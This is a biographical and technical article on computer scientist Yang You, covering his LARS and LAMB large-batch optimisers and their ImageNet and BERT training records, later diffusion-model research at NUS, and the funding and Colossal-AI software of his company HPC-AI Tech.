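# Yang You: career, research and company

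## Academic career: from China to Berkeley and Singapore

Yang You (尤洋; You is the family name) is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS). He works on training AI models faster and more cheaply by spreading the work over many processors. He became known for two training methods, LARS and LAMB. According to his staff page (NUS Computing, *Yang YOU*), his teams broke the speed record for training on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition task, in 2017 and for training the language model BERT in 2019. In 2021 he founded the company HPC-AI Tech (Luchen in Chinese).

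### The ideas behind the work

High-performance computing (HPC) means splitting one large task over many processors that work at the same time. Distributed training does this for the training of an AI model, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how wrong the outputs are, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The optimiser is the rule that turns measured errors into parameter changes, and the learning rate sets how large each change is. Training takes longer than necessary if the changes are too small, and changes that are too large can undo what the model has already learnt.

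Batch size is the number of examples the model processes before the optimiser updates the parameters once. In NUS News' *Teaching a computer to think like a human* (2022), You compared it to the number of books a child reads each day. A child with 1,000 books can read 10 a day for 100 days or 100 a day for 10 days. The second plan is quicker, but nobody can be sure how much the child will learn. Similarly, a model's accuracy tends to fall as batch size grows.

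Why would anyone want large batches, then? The answer lies in how the processors share the work. In the commonest arrangement, data parallelism, every processor holds a full copy of the model and takes its own slice of the batch. Before each update the processors must pool their results, or the copies would drift apart. Each pooling moves roughly as many numbers as the model has parameters. Call that |W|. With n training examples, E passes through them and a batch size of B, training takes E × n / B updates, so the data moved comes to

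|W| × E × n / B.

Increasing B reduces the traffic without changing the arithmetic. In the book example, going from 10 to 100 a day cuts the number of updates from 100 to 10.

Communication between processors slows training because sending a number over the network takes far longer than calculating with it, and the delay before a message starts to arrive is longer still. In his doctoral dissertation, *Fast and Accurate Machine Learning on Distributed Systems and Supercomputers*, You (2020) put the time for one arithmetic operation on an NVIDIA P100 graphics chip at about 0.9 × 10⁻¹³ seconds. If the batch size stays fixed, adding processors leaves each one with less arithmetic but just as much data to exchange, and past some point they mostly wait for one another. By You's account, the largest supercomputers of 2017 could carry out 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, but researchers could not use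 even 1% of that to train a single state-of-the-art model.

### From Beijing to Berkeley

Yang You states in his CV that he entered China Agricultural University in 2009, finished the four-year computer science degree in three years, and ranked first of the 52 students in its honours programme. He then took a master's degree in computer science at Tsinghua University, from 2012 to July 2015. He is often described as having ranked first of 134 students there. That ranking comes from Tsinghua's selection of outstanding graduates, so it is not based only on exam marks.

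At Tsinghua he worked with Haohuan Fu and Guangwen Yang, and as an exchange student at Georgia Tech he worked with David Bader and Rich Vuduc. His papers from those years are mostly about making existing algorithms run well on particular chips. One of them, on a classifier called the support vector machine, reported speed-ups of 4.4 to 84 times over the standard software on Intel's many-core processors.

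In the acknowledgements to his dissertation, Yang You recalls hearing James Demmel, a Berkeley specialist in numerical computing, give the keynote at the International Parallel and Distributed Processing Symposium (IPDPS) in Boston in 2013, and deciding there that he wanted to be Demmel's student. Jason Riedy, a former student of Demmel's, later introduced them by email. *CA-SVM*, a paper You wrote with Demmel and other colleagues, was presented at IPDPS in Hyderabad in May 2015, three months before You began his doctorate. It was one of four papers, out of 496 submissions, to win a best paper award.

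### A classifier that avoids communication

The Hyderabad paper is the clearest early example of the approach You has followed since, changing the algorithm itself to reduce communication between processors. *Design and Implementation of a Communication-Optimal Classifier for Distributed Kernel Support Vector Machines*, the extended journal version by You, Demmel and colleagues, gives the fullest account and also forms a chapter of the dissertation.

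A support vector machine (SVM) learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into two classes. Each example is a point in space, with a label y of +1 or −1. Training gives every point a weight α, which is zero for most of them; the points with non-zero weights are the support vectors. For a new point x the SVM then computes

ŷ = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

and the sign of the sum decides the class. K, the kernel, measures how alike two points are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which falls almost to zero when the points lie far apart.

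Training takes much more computation than prediction. The usual training algorithm, sequential minimal optimisation (SMO), adjusts two weights at a time, then updates an error value for every training point. On a cluster, those points are stored on different machines, so every step requires messages between them, and the number of steps grows with the number of points. In one small test on eight machines, a distributed version of SMO made 335,186 communication operations that carried about 101 bytes each. Yang You and colleagues found that SMO could spend as much as 70% of its running time on network communication. By their analysis, the problem had to grow at least with the cube of the number of processors to keep the machines equally busy, so doubling the processors required a problem at least eight times as large.

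They moved away from this in stages. An existing method, Cascade SVM, trains separate SVMs on separate machines and merges them in pairs, so half of the working machines become idle after each round. In one profiled run on eight machines, the last round took nearly half the time, with one machine working and seven idle.

The next design had no merging step. Because distant points hardly affect a Gaussian kernel, it grouped the training points by location, trained an independent SVM on each group, and assigned each new point to the SVM with the nearest group centre. In the small eight-machine test, this took 24 communication operations, compared with 335,186 for distributed SMO. The volume of data sent only halved, from 34 to 17 megabytes, because the machines still had to sort the points into groups and send them out. The groups were also uneven. In another test, one processor had 35,137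 points and another had 9,685. Two further variants made the groups equal in size. One of them, first come first served (FCFS), assigned each point to the nearest centre that still had room.

The last version, CA-SVM, splits the data evenly at random or leaves it on the machines that already hold it, without any grouping. It then trains one SVM on each machine, with no communication between machines.

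You and his co-authors tested the methods on two supercomputers, Hopper and Edison, at the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center. The figures below are accuracy and running time on six public datasets.

| Dataset | Distributed SMO | FCFS-SVM | CA-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 84.3%, 5.64 s | 83.6%, 1.21 s | 83.1%, 0.96 s |
| face | 98.0%, 358 s | 98.0%, 65.3 s | 98.0%, 66.4 s |
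| gisette | 97.6%, 8.1 s | 96.5%, 2.48 s | 94.0%, 2.9 s |
| ijcnn | 98.7%, 23.8 s | 98.5%, 3.6 s | 98.0%, 3.4 s |
| usps | 99.2%, 65.9 s | 99.0%, 30.1 s | 98.9%, 24.5 s |
| webspam | 98.9%, 269.1 s | 98.3%, 21.2 s | 96.9%, 17.3 s |

CA-SVM ran 3 to 16 times faster than distributed SMO, and 7 times faster on average. It also scaled better. On a seventh dataset, epsilon, the team increased the number of processors from 96 to 1,536 and increased the data in proportion. CA-SVM's time rose from 6.1 to 6.4 seconds, while distributed SMO's rose from 14.4 to 183 seconds.

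CA-SVM's speed-up came with a loss of accuracy, averaging 1.3 percentage points and reaching 3.6 on gisette. The paper calls losses of this size tolerable, but that depends on the use. On webspam, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.9%, which nearly triples the errors. The loss comes from splitting the data randomly. Using only the nearest SVM makes sense if that SVM was trained on the points in its own neighbourhood, and a random split doesn't preserve neighbourhoods. FCFS-SVM does preserve them and never lost more than 1.1 points, with an average speed-up of 6 instead of 7. On this table it looks like the better choice for most users, though its advantage shrinks on very large machines, where the grouping step takes longer.

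Avoided communication accounts for only part of the speed-up, because the comparison is between one large model and many small ones. With the epsilon data held at 128,000 points, using sixteen times as many processors cut CA-SVM's time from 1,095 seconds to 6. Communication savings cannot explain that speed-up of about 180 times. SVM training time grows much faster than the number of points, so many small SVMs take far less computation than one large one. You acknowledges in the dissertation that CA-SVM would be faster than plain SMO even on a single machine that trained on the parts in turn.

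### The doctorate

You worked under Demmel from August 2015 until the summer of 2020. Kurt Keutzer and Ming Gu were the other members of his dissertation committee. He counts 13 papers finished under Demmel's supervision. He also held several industry internships and names as his mentors Jonathan Hseu and Jing Li at Google, Boris Ginsburg at NVIDIA, Yuxiong He at Microsoft, and Rajesh Bordawekar and David Kung at IBM. *Welcome to Yang You's homepage!* also lists Intel under his industry experience. Ginsburg co-authored the first LARS paper with him, and Li and Hseu co-authored the LAMB paper.

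During these years his subject shifted from SVMs to neural networks, whose training is harder to split up. An SVM has a single best solution that an algorithm can approach in many ways, but a neural network has no such guarantee, and a change made to save communication can leave it with a worse result. The dissertation describes its contribution as "increasing parallelism while changing algorithms as needed to maintain efficiency by avoiding communication", which applies to both the SVM and neural-network chapters.

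### Singapore

Yang You joined NUS as an assistant professor in August 2020, the month his CV gives for the end of his doctorate. A 2020 speaker biography from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, already lists him in the post. In January 2021 he became a Presidential Young Professor, a title NUS gives to early-career academics it expects to do exceptionally well. Both posts are tenure-track, meaning that they can lead to a permanent appointment. His NUS staff page still listed him as a Presidential Young Professor in September 2026.

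You's teaching has changed with the field. His first course, in autumn 2020, covered the link between computer systems and deep learning, and the staff page now lists a course on neural networks and an introduction to large language models. His CV, whose latest dated award is from December 2025, lists eight doctoral graduates, thirteen current doctoral students and about ninety papers since his own doctorate. Most of those papers have a student as first author and You as corresponding author, so his later work is better seen as the output of a laboratory he directs than as his alone.

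### Honours

He received the first of his larger awards, a Siebel Scholarship, in 2014 while at Tsinghua. He was one of 85 students chosen from leading universities around the world. By his account, the scholarship was worth 35,000 US dollars and went to five of the 134 students in his group.

At Berkeley he received a George Michael Memorial HPC Fellowship, a 5,000-dollar award from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society for doctoral students in high-performance computing. IEEE Computer Society's *Shaden Smith and Yang You Announced as Recipients...* (2017) cites his design of accurate, fast and scalable machine-learning algorithms for distributed systems. It highlights a paper on training neural networks that cut the share of time spent on communication from 87% to 14%, and credits it with a fivefold gain in the speed of data transfer. The fivefold figure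 probably describes training as a whole, because if the computing time stayed the same, such a drop would make communication about 40 times faster and the whole run between six and seven times faster.

Yang You received the Lotfi A. Zadeh Prize in April 2020. Berkeley gives it to a graduating doctoral student for outstanding contributions to soft computing, which covers methods, such as neural networks, that work with approximation and uncertainty.

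You received two more honours in 2021, after he had moved to Singapore. Forbes put him on its 30 Under 30 Asia list, in the healthcare and science category, for the 2017 ImageNet record, according to NUS Computing's *NUS Presidential Young Professor Yang You makes Forbes' '30 Under 30 Asia' list* (2021). The list has 300 names, and Demmel and Beng Chin Ooi of NUS had nominated him. He also won the early career award of the IEEE Computer Society's technical consortium on high-performance computing (TCHPC), which goes each year to at most three researchers within five years of their doctorates. According to NUS Computing's *NUS Presidential Young Professor Yang You wins IEEE TCHPC Early Career Researchers Award* (2021), he won it for his deep-learning algorithms for distributed systems, and Demmel had again nominated him. Of all his honours, this is the best evidence of his standing among specialists,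 since it is awarded for several years of research in his own field.

Berkeley nominated him for the ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award in 2020, one of two nominees from the 81 students who received doctorates in electrical engineering and computer science there that year. He did not win, though the award is sometimes listed alongside his honours. In 2021 he received an honourable mention for a separate dissertation award from the ACM's special interest group on high-performance computing.

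## Faster training with large batches: LARS, LAMB and later work

A large batch cuts the traffic between processors because each one does more work between updates. If 512 processors share a batch of 1,024 images, each one gets two images per update, compared with 64 for a batch of 32,768. In 2017, however, training with large batches lowered accuracy.

In *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017), Yang You, Igor Gitman and Boris Ginsburg measured how far accuracy fell with larger batches on AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Gitman, from Carnegie Mellon, and You were interns that summer at NVIDIA, where Ginsburg worked. With a batch of 512, AlexNet classified 58% of ImageNet's test images correctly. The best the researchers could get was 53.1% with a batch of 4,096 and 44.8% with 8,192.

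With a batch eight times as large, training makes one eighth as many updates in each epoch (pass through the data), so the parameters don't change enough unless each update is larger. The standard remedy was to raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and to use warm-up, which means starting with a small rate and increasing it over the first few epochs. Researchers at Facebook had used this recipe to train ResNet-50, an image network deeper than AlexNet, with a batch of 8,192 and no loss of accuracy. It failed on AlexNet because a batch of 4,096 required a learning rate of 0.08, and training broke down above 0.06.

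A rival explanation was that large batches lead to solutions that fit the training images but do badly on new ones. You and his co-authors tested this on a modified AlexNet. The gap between training error and test error was about the same with batches of 256 and 8,192, so they concluded that the network had not trained enough.

### LARS

A neural network is a stack of layers, each with its own weights. For each layer, training produces a gradient, which describes how the error changes as that layer's weights change. The three authors compared the overall size (the norm) of each layer's weights with the norm of its gradient. After one update of the modified AlexNet, the norm of the weights was 5.76 times that of the gradient in the first layer and 1,345 times in one of the last layers.

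Suppose layer A has weights of norm 10 and a gradient of norm 0.1, while layer B's weights and gradient both have norm 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, A changes by 0.001, or 0.01% of its size, and B changes by 0.01, or 1% of its size. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold would change A by a useful 1%, but it would also change B by 100% and probably destroy whatever B had learnt.

LARS (Layer-wise Adaptive Rate Scaling) gives each layer its own rate. For a layer with weights w and gradient g, leaving out momentum (the practice of carrying part of the previous step over into the next one), the update is

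w ← w − γ × η × ‖w‖ / (‖g‖ + λ‖w‖) × (g + λw).

Here γ is the global learning rate, η is a small constant (0.001 in their experiments) and λ sets the weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero. The fraction is the trust ratio. Folding η into the learning rate and leaving out weight decay gives a trust ratio of 100 for layer A and 1 for layer B. Layer A then moves by 0.01 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.1 and layer B by 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01, so each changes by 1% of its size. The size of the gradient cancels out, so the gradient determines only the direction of each step.

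With LARS, AlexNet reached 58.2% accuracy at a batch size of 8,192, compared with 58.7% at 512. ResNet-50 reached 73.0% at both 256 and 16,384, and 72.3% at 32,768. The abstract's description of that last result as "without loss in accuracy" is slightly generous. The modified AlexNet fell from 60.2% to 57.8% at 32,768, and recovered to 59.9% only with twice as many epochs, which doubled the computation. All these runs used a single machine with eight graphics chips, which processed the largest batches in pieces. The results showed that training with very large batches could work, but not how fast it would be on a machine big enough to take advantage of them.

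### The ImageNet times

In *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017), You, Zhao Zhang, Cho-Jui Hsieh, Demmel and Keutzer ran LARS on Stampede 2, a supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, where Zhang worked. Hsieh was then at UC Davis. The paper won the best paper award at the International Conference on Parallel Processing (ICPP) in 2018.

Sources cite several different training times from this paper because it covers two networks and two kinds of Intel chip: ordinary server processors (CPUs) and Knights Landing (KNL), a processor with many small cores.

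| Network | Time | Hardware | Batch size | Epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11 min | 1,024 CPUs | 32,768 | 100 | 58.6% |
| AlexNet | 24 min | 512 KNLs | 32,768 | 100 | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 14 min | 2,048 KNLs | 32,768 | 64 | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 min | 2,048 KNLs | 32,768 | 90 | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 31 min | 1,600 CPUs | 16,000 | 90 | 75.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 48 min | 1,024 CPUs | 32,768 | 90 | 75.4% |

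The 11-minute figure is for AlexNet, which needs about a fifth as much arithmetic per image as ResNet-50. The full ResNet-50 run took 20 minutes.

You and his co-authors compared their 14-minute run with the best competing result, by Akiba and colleagues, which took 15 minutes on 1,024 NVIDIA P100 chips. Both runs reached 74.9% accuracy. By You's estimate, one P100 is equivalent to about two KNLs, so the two machines were roughly equal. But Akiba's team ran 90 epochs in its 15 minutes, while You's team needed 20 minutes for 90. You's ResNet-50 record is therefore for the time needed to reach a given accuracy, not for raw processing speed.

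These records did not last long. By February 2019, researchers at SenseTime and their collaborators had cut the AlexNet time to 1.5 minutes (*Optimizing Network Performance for Distributed DNN Training on GPU Clusters*, 2019). *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports that ImageNet training time fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020.

Large batches made training much faster but barely reduced the total machine time. With a batch of 256, ResNet-50 took 45 hours on 16 KNLs, or 720 chip-hours. The 20-minute run on 2,048 KNLs was 135 times faster and took 683 chip-hours. Larger batches can reduce machine time substantially when the hardware stays fixed. On one eight-chip NVIDIA machine, increasing the batch from 512 to 4,096 cut AlexNet's training from about six hours to a little over two. The arithmetic was the same, but the chips ran more efficiently and exchanged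 less data.

### LAMB and the BERT record

LARS worked poorly on BERT, which Google had released in 2018. BERT was usually judged by its F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answers) on a question-answering test called SQuAD. The original model scored 90.4. With LARS, the score was 89.6 at a batch size of 16,384, and training diverged at 32,768.

You was by then a student researcher at Google Brain. *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019) turned LARS into a general recipe. For each layer, it takes the update that an existing optimiser proposes, rescales it to length 1, and multiplies it by the size of that layer's weights. The recipe gives LARS when applied to gradient descent with momentum, and LAMB when applied to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. You's co-authors were Jing Li, Sashank Reddi, Jonathan Hseu, Sanjiv Kumar, Srinadh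 Bhojanapalli and Xiaodan Song of Google, along with Demmel, Keutzer and Hsieh.

LAMB takes from Adam two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient squared:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ after t updates. It then computes r = m / √(v + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one parameter has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another a steady gradient of 1, r is close to 1 for both. Adam thus evens out differences between parameters within a layer, which LARS leaves alone. LAMB adds the trust ratio on top:

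w ← w − γ × φ(‖w‖) / ‖r + λw‖ × (r + λw).

The function φ only keeps the weight norm between a lower and an upper limit. Between those limits, every layer again changes by the same fraction of its size.

The BERT results all come from Google's TPU v3 chips.

| Optimiser | Batch size | Updates | Chips | Time | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 512 | 1,000,000 | 16 | 81.4 h | 90.4 |
| LAMB | 512 | 1,000,000 | 16 | 82.8 h | 91.8 |
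| LAMB | 32,768 | 15,625 | 1,024 | 101 min | 91.5 |
| LAMB | 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 1,024 | 76 min | 90.6 |

BERT trains on short passages for nine tenths of the time and on longer ones at the end. The 76-minute run used a smaller batch for the longer passages because the chips' memory could not hold 65,536 of them. At the switch, the team dropped the learning rate to zero and warmed it up again, which kept training stable. The run scored almost a point lower on F1 than the 101-minute one but still beat the original.

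Again, the method saved time but not chip-hours. Training took 81.4 hours on 16 chips and 76 minutes on 1,024 chips, which is about 1,300 chip-hours in both cases. The time fell because Google had 64 times as many chips available and LAMB let it use them without waste. *Accelerated Large Batch Optimization of BERT Pretraining in 54 minutes* (2020) appears from its title to have beaten that record as well.

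### Would an ordinary optimiser have done as well?

Part of the case for LAMB was that other optimizers did poorly. You and his co-authors had tuned AdamW, a common version of Adam, but it scored only 88.1 at a batch size of 16,384 and gave no reasonable result with the two-batch scheme.

Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) disputed this in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*. Four of the five authors worked at Google Brain, where You had developed LAMB, and the LAMB paper's acknowledgements name one of them, George Dahl. They first made 50 runs of the best published LARS setup for ResNet-50, with a batch size of 32,768 and 2,512 updates. The median accuracy was 75.97%, and 35 runs reached the target of 75.9%. They then replaced LARS with Nesterov momentum, a method from 1983 with no layer-wise scaling, and tuned its settings from scratch. The median was again 75.97%, and 34 runs reached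 the target.

On BERT, the Adam tuned by Nado and his co-authors scored 91.58 at a batch size of 32,768, against LAMB's published 91.48, and 91.04 against 90.58 with the two-batch scheme. With a batch size of 65,536 throughout, it reached 90.46 in 7,818 updates, fewer than LAMB had needed. They traced part of the earlier failure to Google's public BERT code, which You's team had used for its comparison. That code's version of Adam lacked the correction for averages that start at zero, and a mistake in its learning-rate schedule caused a sudden jump after warm-up.

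The LAMB paper proves that LARS and LAMB converge at a rate that depends on the average curvature of the layers, whereas the bound for plain gradient descent depends on the largest. Nado and colleagues also challenged this analysis. They showed that Adam satisfies a similar bound, and pointed out that all these proofs assume no momentum, although in practice the methods are run with it.

The strongest defence of LAMB is that Yang You and his co-authors barely tuned it in the 2019 paper. They scaled its learning rate with the square root of the batch size instead of tuning it again for each size, whereas the 2021 team searched over Adam's learning rate, averaging constants, warm-up and weight decay separately for each phase. The BERT comparison disproves the claim that Adam cannot handle such batches, but because of this difference in tuning, it doesn't show that Adam is better. A further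 ResNet-50 test, with more updates and a simple schedule, gave little sign that LAMB is easier to tune. LAMB and Adam scored about the same, and LAMB's score fell to 27.3% unless Adam handled certain small groups of parameters.

On this evidence, the claim that the training records required a new optimiser does not hold, though the records themselves remain valid. Nado's team left open whether layer-wise scaling has some other benefit.

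### Use today

Both methods spread quickly. *A Hitchhiker's Guide On Distributed Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls LARS the state of the art for large batches. By 2021, LARS was one of two optimisers allowed in the standard ImageNet category of MLPerf, the main competition in training speed. The winners of the two latest rounds had used it. Microsoft and NVIDIA had by then added LAMB to their training software. Part of this popularity came from MLPerf's rules, which gave entrants little freedom to try other optimisers.

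Large language model training has since moved to other optimisers. Lou and You (2026), in *OrScale*, describe Muon, a newer optimiser, as well established in current large-scale training, citing the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) treats LARS mainly as a method for image networks whose principle shaped later optimisers. LAMB also trailed AdamW in You's own recent results on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, reaching 92.4% against 93.1% with the learning rate tuned for each optimiser. LARS and LAMB now look like specialist tools, though the trust ratio remains in use.

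### Later work at NUS

Two papers from You's group in Singapore that continued the work on optimisers won conference prizes in 2023. *CowClip*, a distinguished paper at the AI conference AAAI, covers training models to predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. Some items appear in the data far more often than others, so the usual rules for scaling the learning rate work poorly. The group limited the gradients separately for each item, raised the batch size from about 1,000 to 128,000, and cut training on one graphics chip from 12 hours to 10 minutes. *CAME*, an outstanding paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, reduces the memory needed for Adam-style running averages.

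In 2026 Google gave You an award for research on TPUs. According to NUS Computing's *NUS Presidential Young Professor Yang You Receives Google Research Award*, the project is to build open-source software for diffusion language models. Most chatbots write one token after another, whereas a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in many of them at once, over several rounds. You argues that existing tools suit only sequential models, and that key-value caching is "fundamentally incompatible" with diffusion. Key-value caching stores intermediate results for words already written so that the model doesn't have to recompute them, but in a diffusion model those results go out of date as other words change. "Incompatible" is too strong, because one of the project's own tools stores such results and refreshes them from time to time.

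The announcement named three projects to come and one finished one, *DiffuSpeech*, a model that answers spoken questions aloud while writing out its reasoning as text. Lou, Wu and colleagues (2026), from NUS and Tencent, converted speech into tokens so that one diffusion model could produce both speech and text. For training, they made 26,387 examples (319 hours of audio) by having other AI models rewrite written questions and answers and read them aloud. With spoken answers, the model scored 68.5%, 33.5% and 49.7% on three question sets, between 3 and 9 points higher than Moshi, the strongest competitor. It is still a research prototype, since it missed two thirds of the questions in one set.

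Ren, Lou and colleagues released *AsyncLane*, with code, in June 2026. Diffusion models usually write text in blocks, finishing one before starting the next. The researchers noticed that a model can often predict the next block with confidence while a few blanks remain in the current one. Once a sentence or line of code has ended and enough of the block is full, their method uses one process to fill the remaining blanks while another continues the text. It was the fastest method in every setting they tried, up to about three times as fast as the next-fastest. They tested it on a single NVIDIA chip handling one request at a time, a much smaller setup than the large groups of TPUs envisaged in the announcement.

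OrScale, from May 2026, brings back the trust ratio. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and reshapes each update so that it pushes about equally hard in all directions. After that, the norm of the update depends only on the shape of the layer, and dividing by it would reveal nothing about how training is going. Lou and You therefore divide by the norm of the complete step that the optimiser is about to take:

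trust ratio = ‖W‖ / (c × ‖λW + sQ‖).

W stands for the layer's weights, Q for the reshaped update, and s for a correction for the layer's shape. The constant c, set once for each layer, makes every ratio start at 1, so training begins as it would under Muon and existing learning rates can be reused. If a layer's weights later double in size, its ratio rises to about 2 and its steps become about twice as long.

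On ordinary language models of 125 million to 1.1 billion parameters, OrScale narrowly beat Muon at three sizes and tied at a fourth. The gain was larger on a 16-billion-parameter model made of many specialised sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. OrScale's final prediction error there was 3.34, against 3.47 for Muon, in the same training time. This was a single run, and all optimisers shared one set of settings. AdamW finished at 5.20, a gap so wide that poor settings probably explain some of it, as Nado's team warned can happen. The announcement presents OrScale as an optimiser for diffusion models on TPUs. The paper's language-model tests cover only sequential models, and the largest ran on NVIDIA chips, so OrScale's value for the Google project is still unproven.

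The remaining tool, ECUpcycle, does not appear to have been released under that name by early December 2026. It is meant to convert an ordinary sequential model into a diffusion model with experts, in which each expert picks the tokens it will process. Normally each token picks its experts, which leaves some experts overloaded and others idle. An expert can only choose if it sees all the tokens at once, which a diffusion model allows. Working independently of You's group, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found in *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* that letting experts choose reached the same training error in about half the time. They then converted an existing diffusion model to this method, but that model already had experts. ECUpcycle would have to create the experts and change the model from sequential generation to diffusion. *DivMoE*,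 a related paper from October 2026, also builds models with experts out of existing ones. Its acknowledgements list ByteDance and Alibaba among the sponsors of You's group, but nothing identifies it as the promised tool.

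## HPC-AI Tech: founding, money and software

Yang You founded HPC-AI Tech in August 2021, a year after he started at NUS. NUS News gave that date in April 2022, as did the venture capital firm 创新工场 (2022), known in English as Sinovation Ventures. In an August 2023 release, published as Synced's *HPC-AI Tech Raises 22 Million USD in Series A Funding*, the company put its founding 18 months earlier, in early 2022. That is too late, because ZhenFund, another venture capital firm, led the company's first funding round in 2021, according to ZhenFund's *Luchen Technology Announced A Hundreds of Million Series A++ Funding Round* (2024).

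Sinovation's frontier technology fund, an investor in the company, invited You to return to China and start a business, according to its manager, Ren Bobing. 明敏, writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, described the early strategy as making the hammer first and looking for nails afterwards. The team planned to spend a year perfecting a general system for training AI models and then offer it to small and medium-sized businesses. You's work on LAMB was a large part of the pitch.

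### Beijing and Singapore

Sources differ on where the company is based. In September 2022, Sinovation described it as a Beijing company with a research centre in Singapore, as did another investor, BlueRun Ventures China, in a release on HPCwire (2022). HPC-AI Tech (2022) announced the same funding without mentioning Beijing and said it had registered its legal entities in Delaware and Singapore. By 2023 it was calling Singapore its headquarters.

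HPC-AI Tech and Luchen appear to be the international and Chinese sides of one business. They have the same founder and software, share investors, and announce the same funding rounds. The announcements do not make clear which legal entity owns which.

Sources also differ on You's title. The company called him its chairman in 2022 and September 2024, but ZhenFund called him Luchen's founder and chief executive on the day of the 2024 announcement. He may hold both posts. None of these announcements names a co-founder. Demmel, You's doctoral supervisor, was an adviser at first and had become chief strategy officer by 2024, when the company had 70 staff.

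### Funding

| Announced | Amount | Name of round | Investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over 10 million yuan (about $1.6 million) | Seed | Sinovation, ZhenFund |
| September 2022 | $6 million, including the seed money | Seed and angel | BlueRun (led the angel round), Sinovation, ZhenFund |
| August 2023 | $22 million | Series A | None |
| September 2024 | $50 million | Series A, or A++ | Singtel Innov8, Sinovation, Capstone, Greater Bay Area Homeland, Lingfeng, Stony Creek |
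| Early 2025 | Not disclosed | Not named | A Beijing state fund |

The company had raised much of the $6 million well before announcing it. In April 2022, NUS reported that it had raised $4.7 million so far and already named BlueRun as an investor.

The $22 million and the $50 million probably overlap. The company called its funding a Series A in both 2023 and 2024, but ZhenFund called the 2024 round a Series A++, which implies an earlier A and A+. IMDA's *HPC-AI Tech*, an entry in a Singapore government directory, lists a Series A and a Series A+, and counts four rounds in the company's first 24 months. It names Singapore Telecom and a Greater Bay Area fund as investors, and similar names appear in the list for the $50 million. The release in AIwire's *HPC-AI Tech Raises $50M to Expand Colossal-AI and Open-Sora AI Platforms* (2024) mentions the $6 million from 2022 but not the $22 million.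 All of this would make sense if the $50 million were the total the company had raised under the Series A label.

This evidence is not conclusive, because investors often join several rounds. ZhenFund described the A++ round alone as worth hundreds of millions, without giving a currency. If it meant yuan, the whole $50 million (about 350 million yuan) could belong to that round. The total announced up to September 2024 was therefore about $56 million if the two figures overlap completely, and $78 million if they don't overlap at all.

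In early 2025, the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, citing Chinese media, reported another funding round. Investors included a fund linked to Beijing E-Town, a state-run development zone. The round came within six months of a 2024 round that another Beijing state fund had joined. The company does not appear to have announced any further funding by early December 2026.

### Colossal-AI

LARS and LAMB assume that each processor can hold the whole model. Colossal-AI, the company's free, open-source software, is for models too large for that. Training needs memory for the parameters, their gradients, the optimiser's running averages and the intermediate results of each layer. In *Colossal-AI*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculated that 10 billion parameters alone take up 20 gigabytes, and that training such a model on even one example could take more than 80 gigabytes. A typical graphics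 chip then had 16 or 32 gigabytes. The paper's eight authors were Yang You and seven people who worked for the company.

The software lets users combine several ways of dividing the work:

- Data parallelism saves time but no memory, since every processor still holds the whole model.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each processor a run of consecutive layers. Each one passes its results to the next, and some sit idle while they wait.
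- Tensor parallelism divides a single layer. A layer is mostly a large table of weights, so each processor can hold part of the table, calculate part of the answer and combine it with the others' parts.
- Sequence parallelism divides a long input, such as a document. Each processor keeps one stretch of it and exchanges intermediate results with the rest.

The paper's main comparison is between methods of tensor parallelism. Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software, cuts each weight table in only one direction. With 64 processors, each holds 1/64 of the weights but a full copy of the layer's input, and all 64 must pool their results. Colossal-AI can instead arrange the processors in an 8 × 8 grid and cut both the weights and the input into blocks, so each processor exchanges data only with others in its row or column.

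If the input contains X numbers and the table contains W, cutting in one direction moves 2 × 63 × X numbers between the processors, while cutting in a grid moves 3 × 7 × (X + W). For a layer 1,024 numbers wide that handles 32 texts of 512 tokens each, X is about 16.8 million and W about 1 million, so the grid reduces the traffic from 2.1 billion numbers to 0.37 billion. Yang You had earlier worked on reducing such traffic for support vector machines.

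Li and colleagues tested the idea by training an image-recognition model on 64 machines, each with one NVIDIA P100 chip. The grid method processed 12.76 images a second, compared with 4.63 for Megatron-LM's one-directional method. The company's headline claim of a 2.76-fold speed-up comes from this test. Part of the gain came from the grid method's lower memory use, which allowed a batch of 512 images, while Megatron-LM's method could fit only 128.

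That baseline was weak. As the paper notes, engineers often keep one-directional splitting within a single machine, where the links between chips are fast. Here it ran across 64 machines, without the pipeline parallelism that Megatron-LM also offers. On a single machine with eight newer chips and fast links between every pair, the one-directional method was the fastest of those tested. The grid method therefore suits large clusters or slow connections, and users with a few well-connected chips have little reason to switch to it.

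Colossal-AI also saves memory through sharding, a method from Microsoft's DeepSpeed software that removes duplicate data. In ordinary data parallelism, each of eight processors stores a full copy of the parameters, gradients and running averages. With sharding, each stores about one eighth and fetches the rest when needed. If the data still doesn't fit, the software can move data into the computer's main memory, which is larger but slower to reach.

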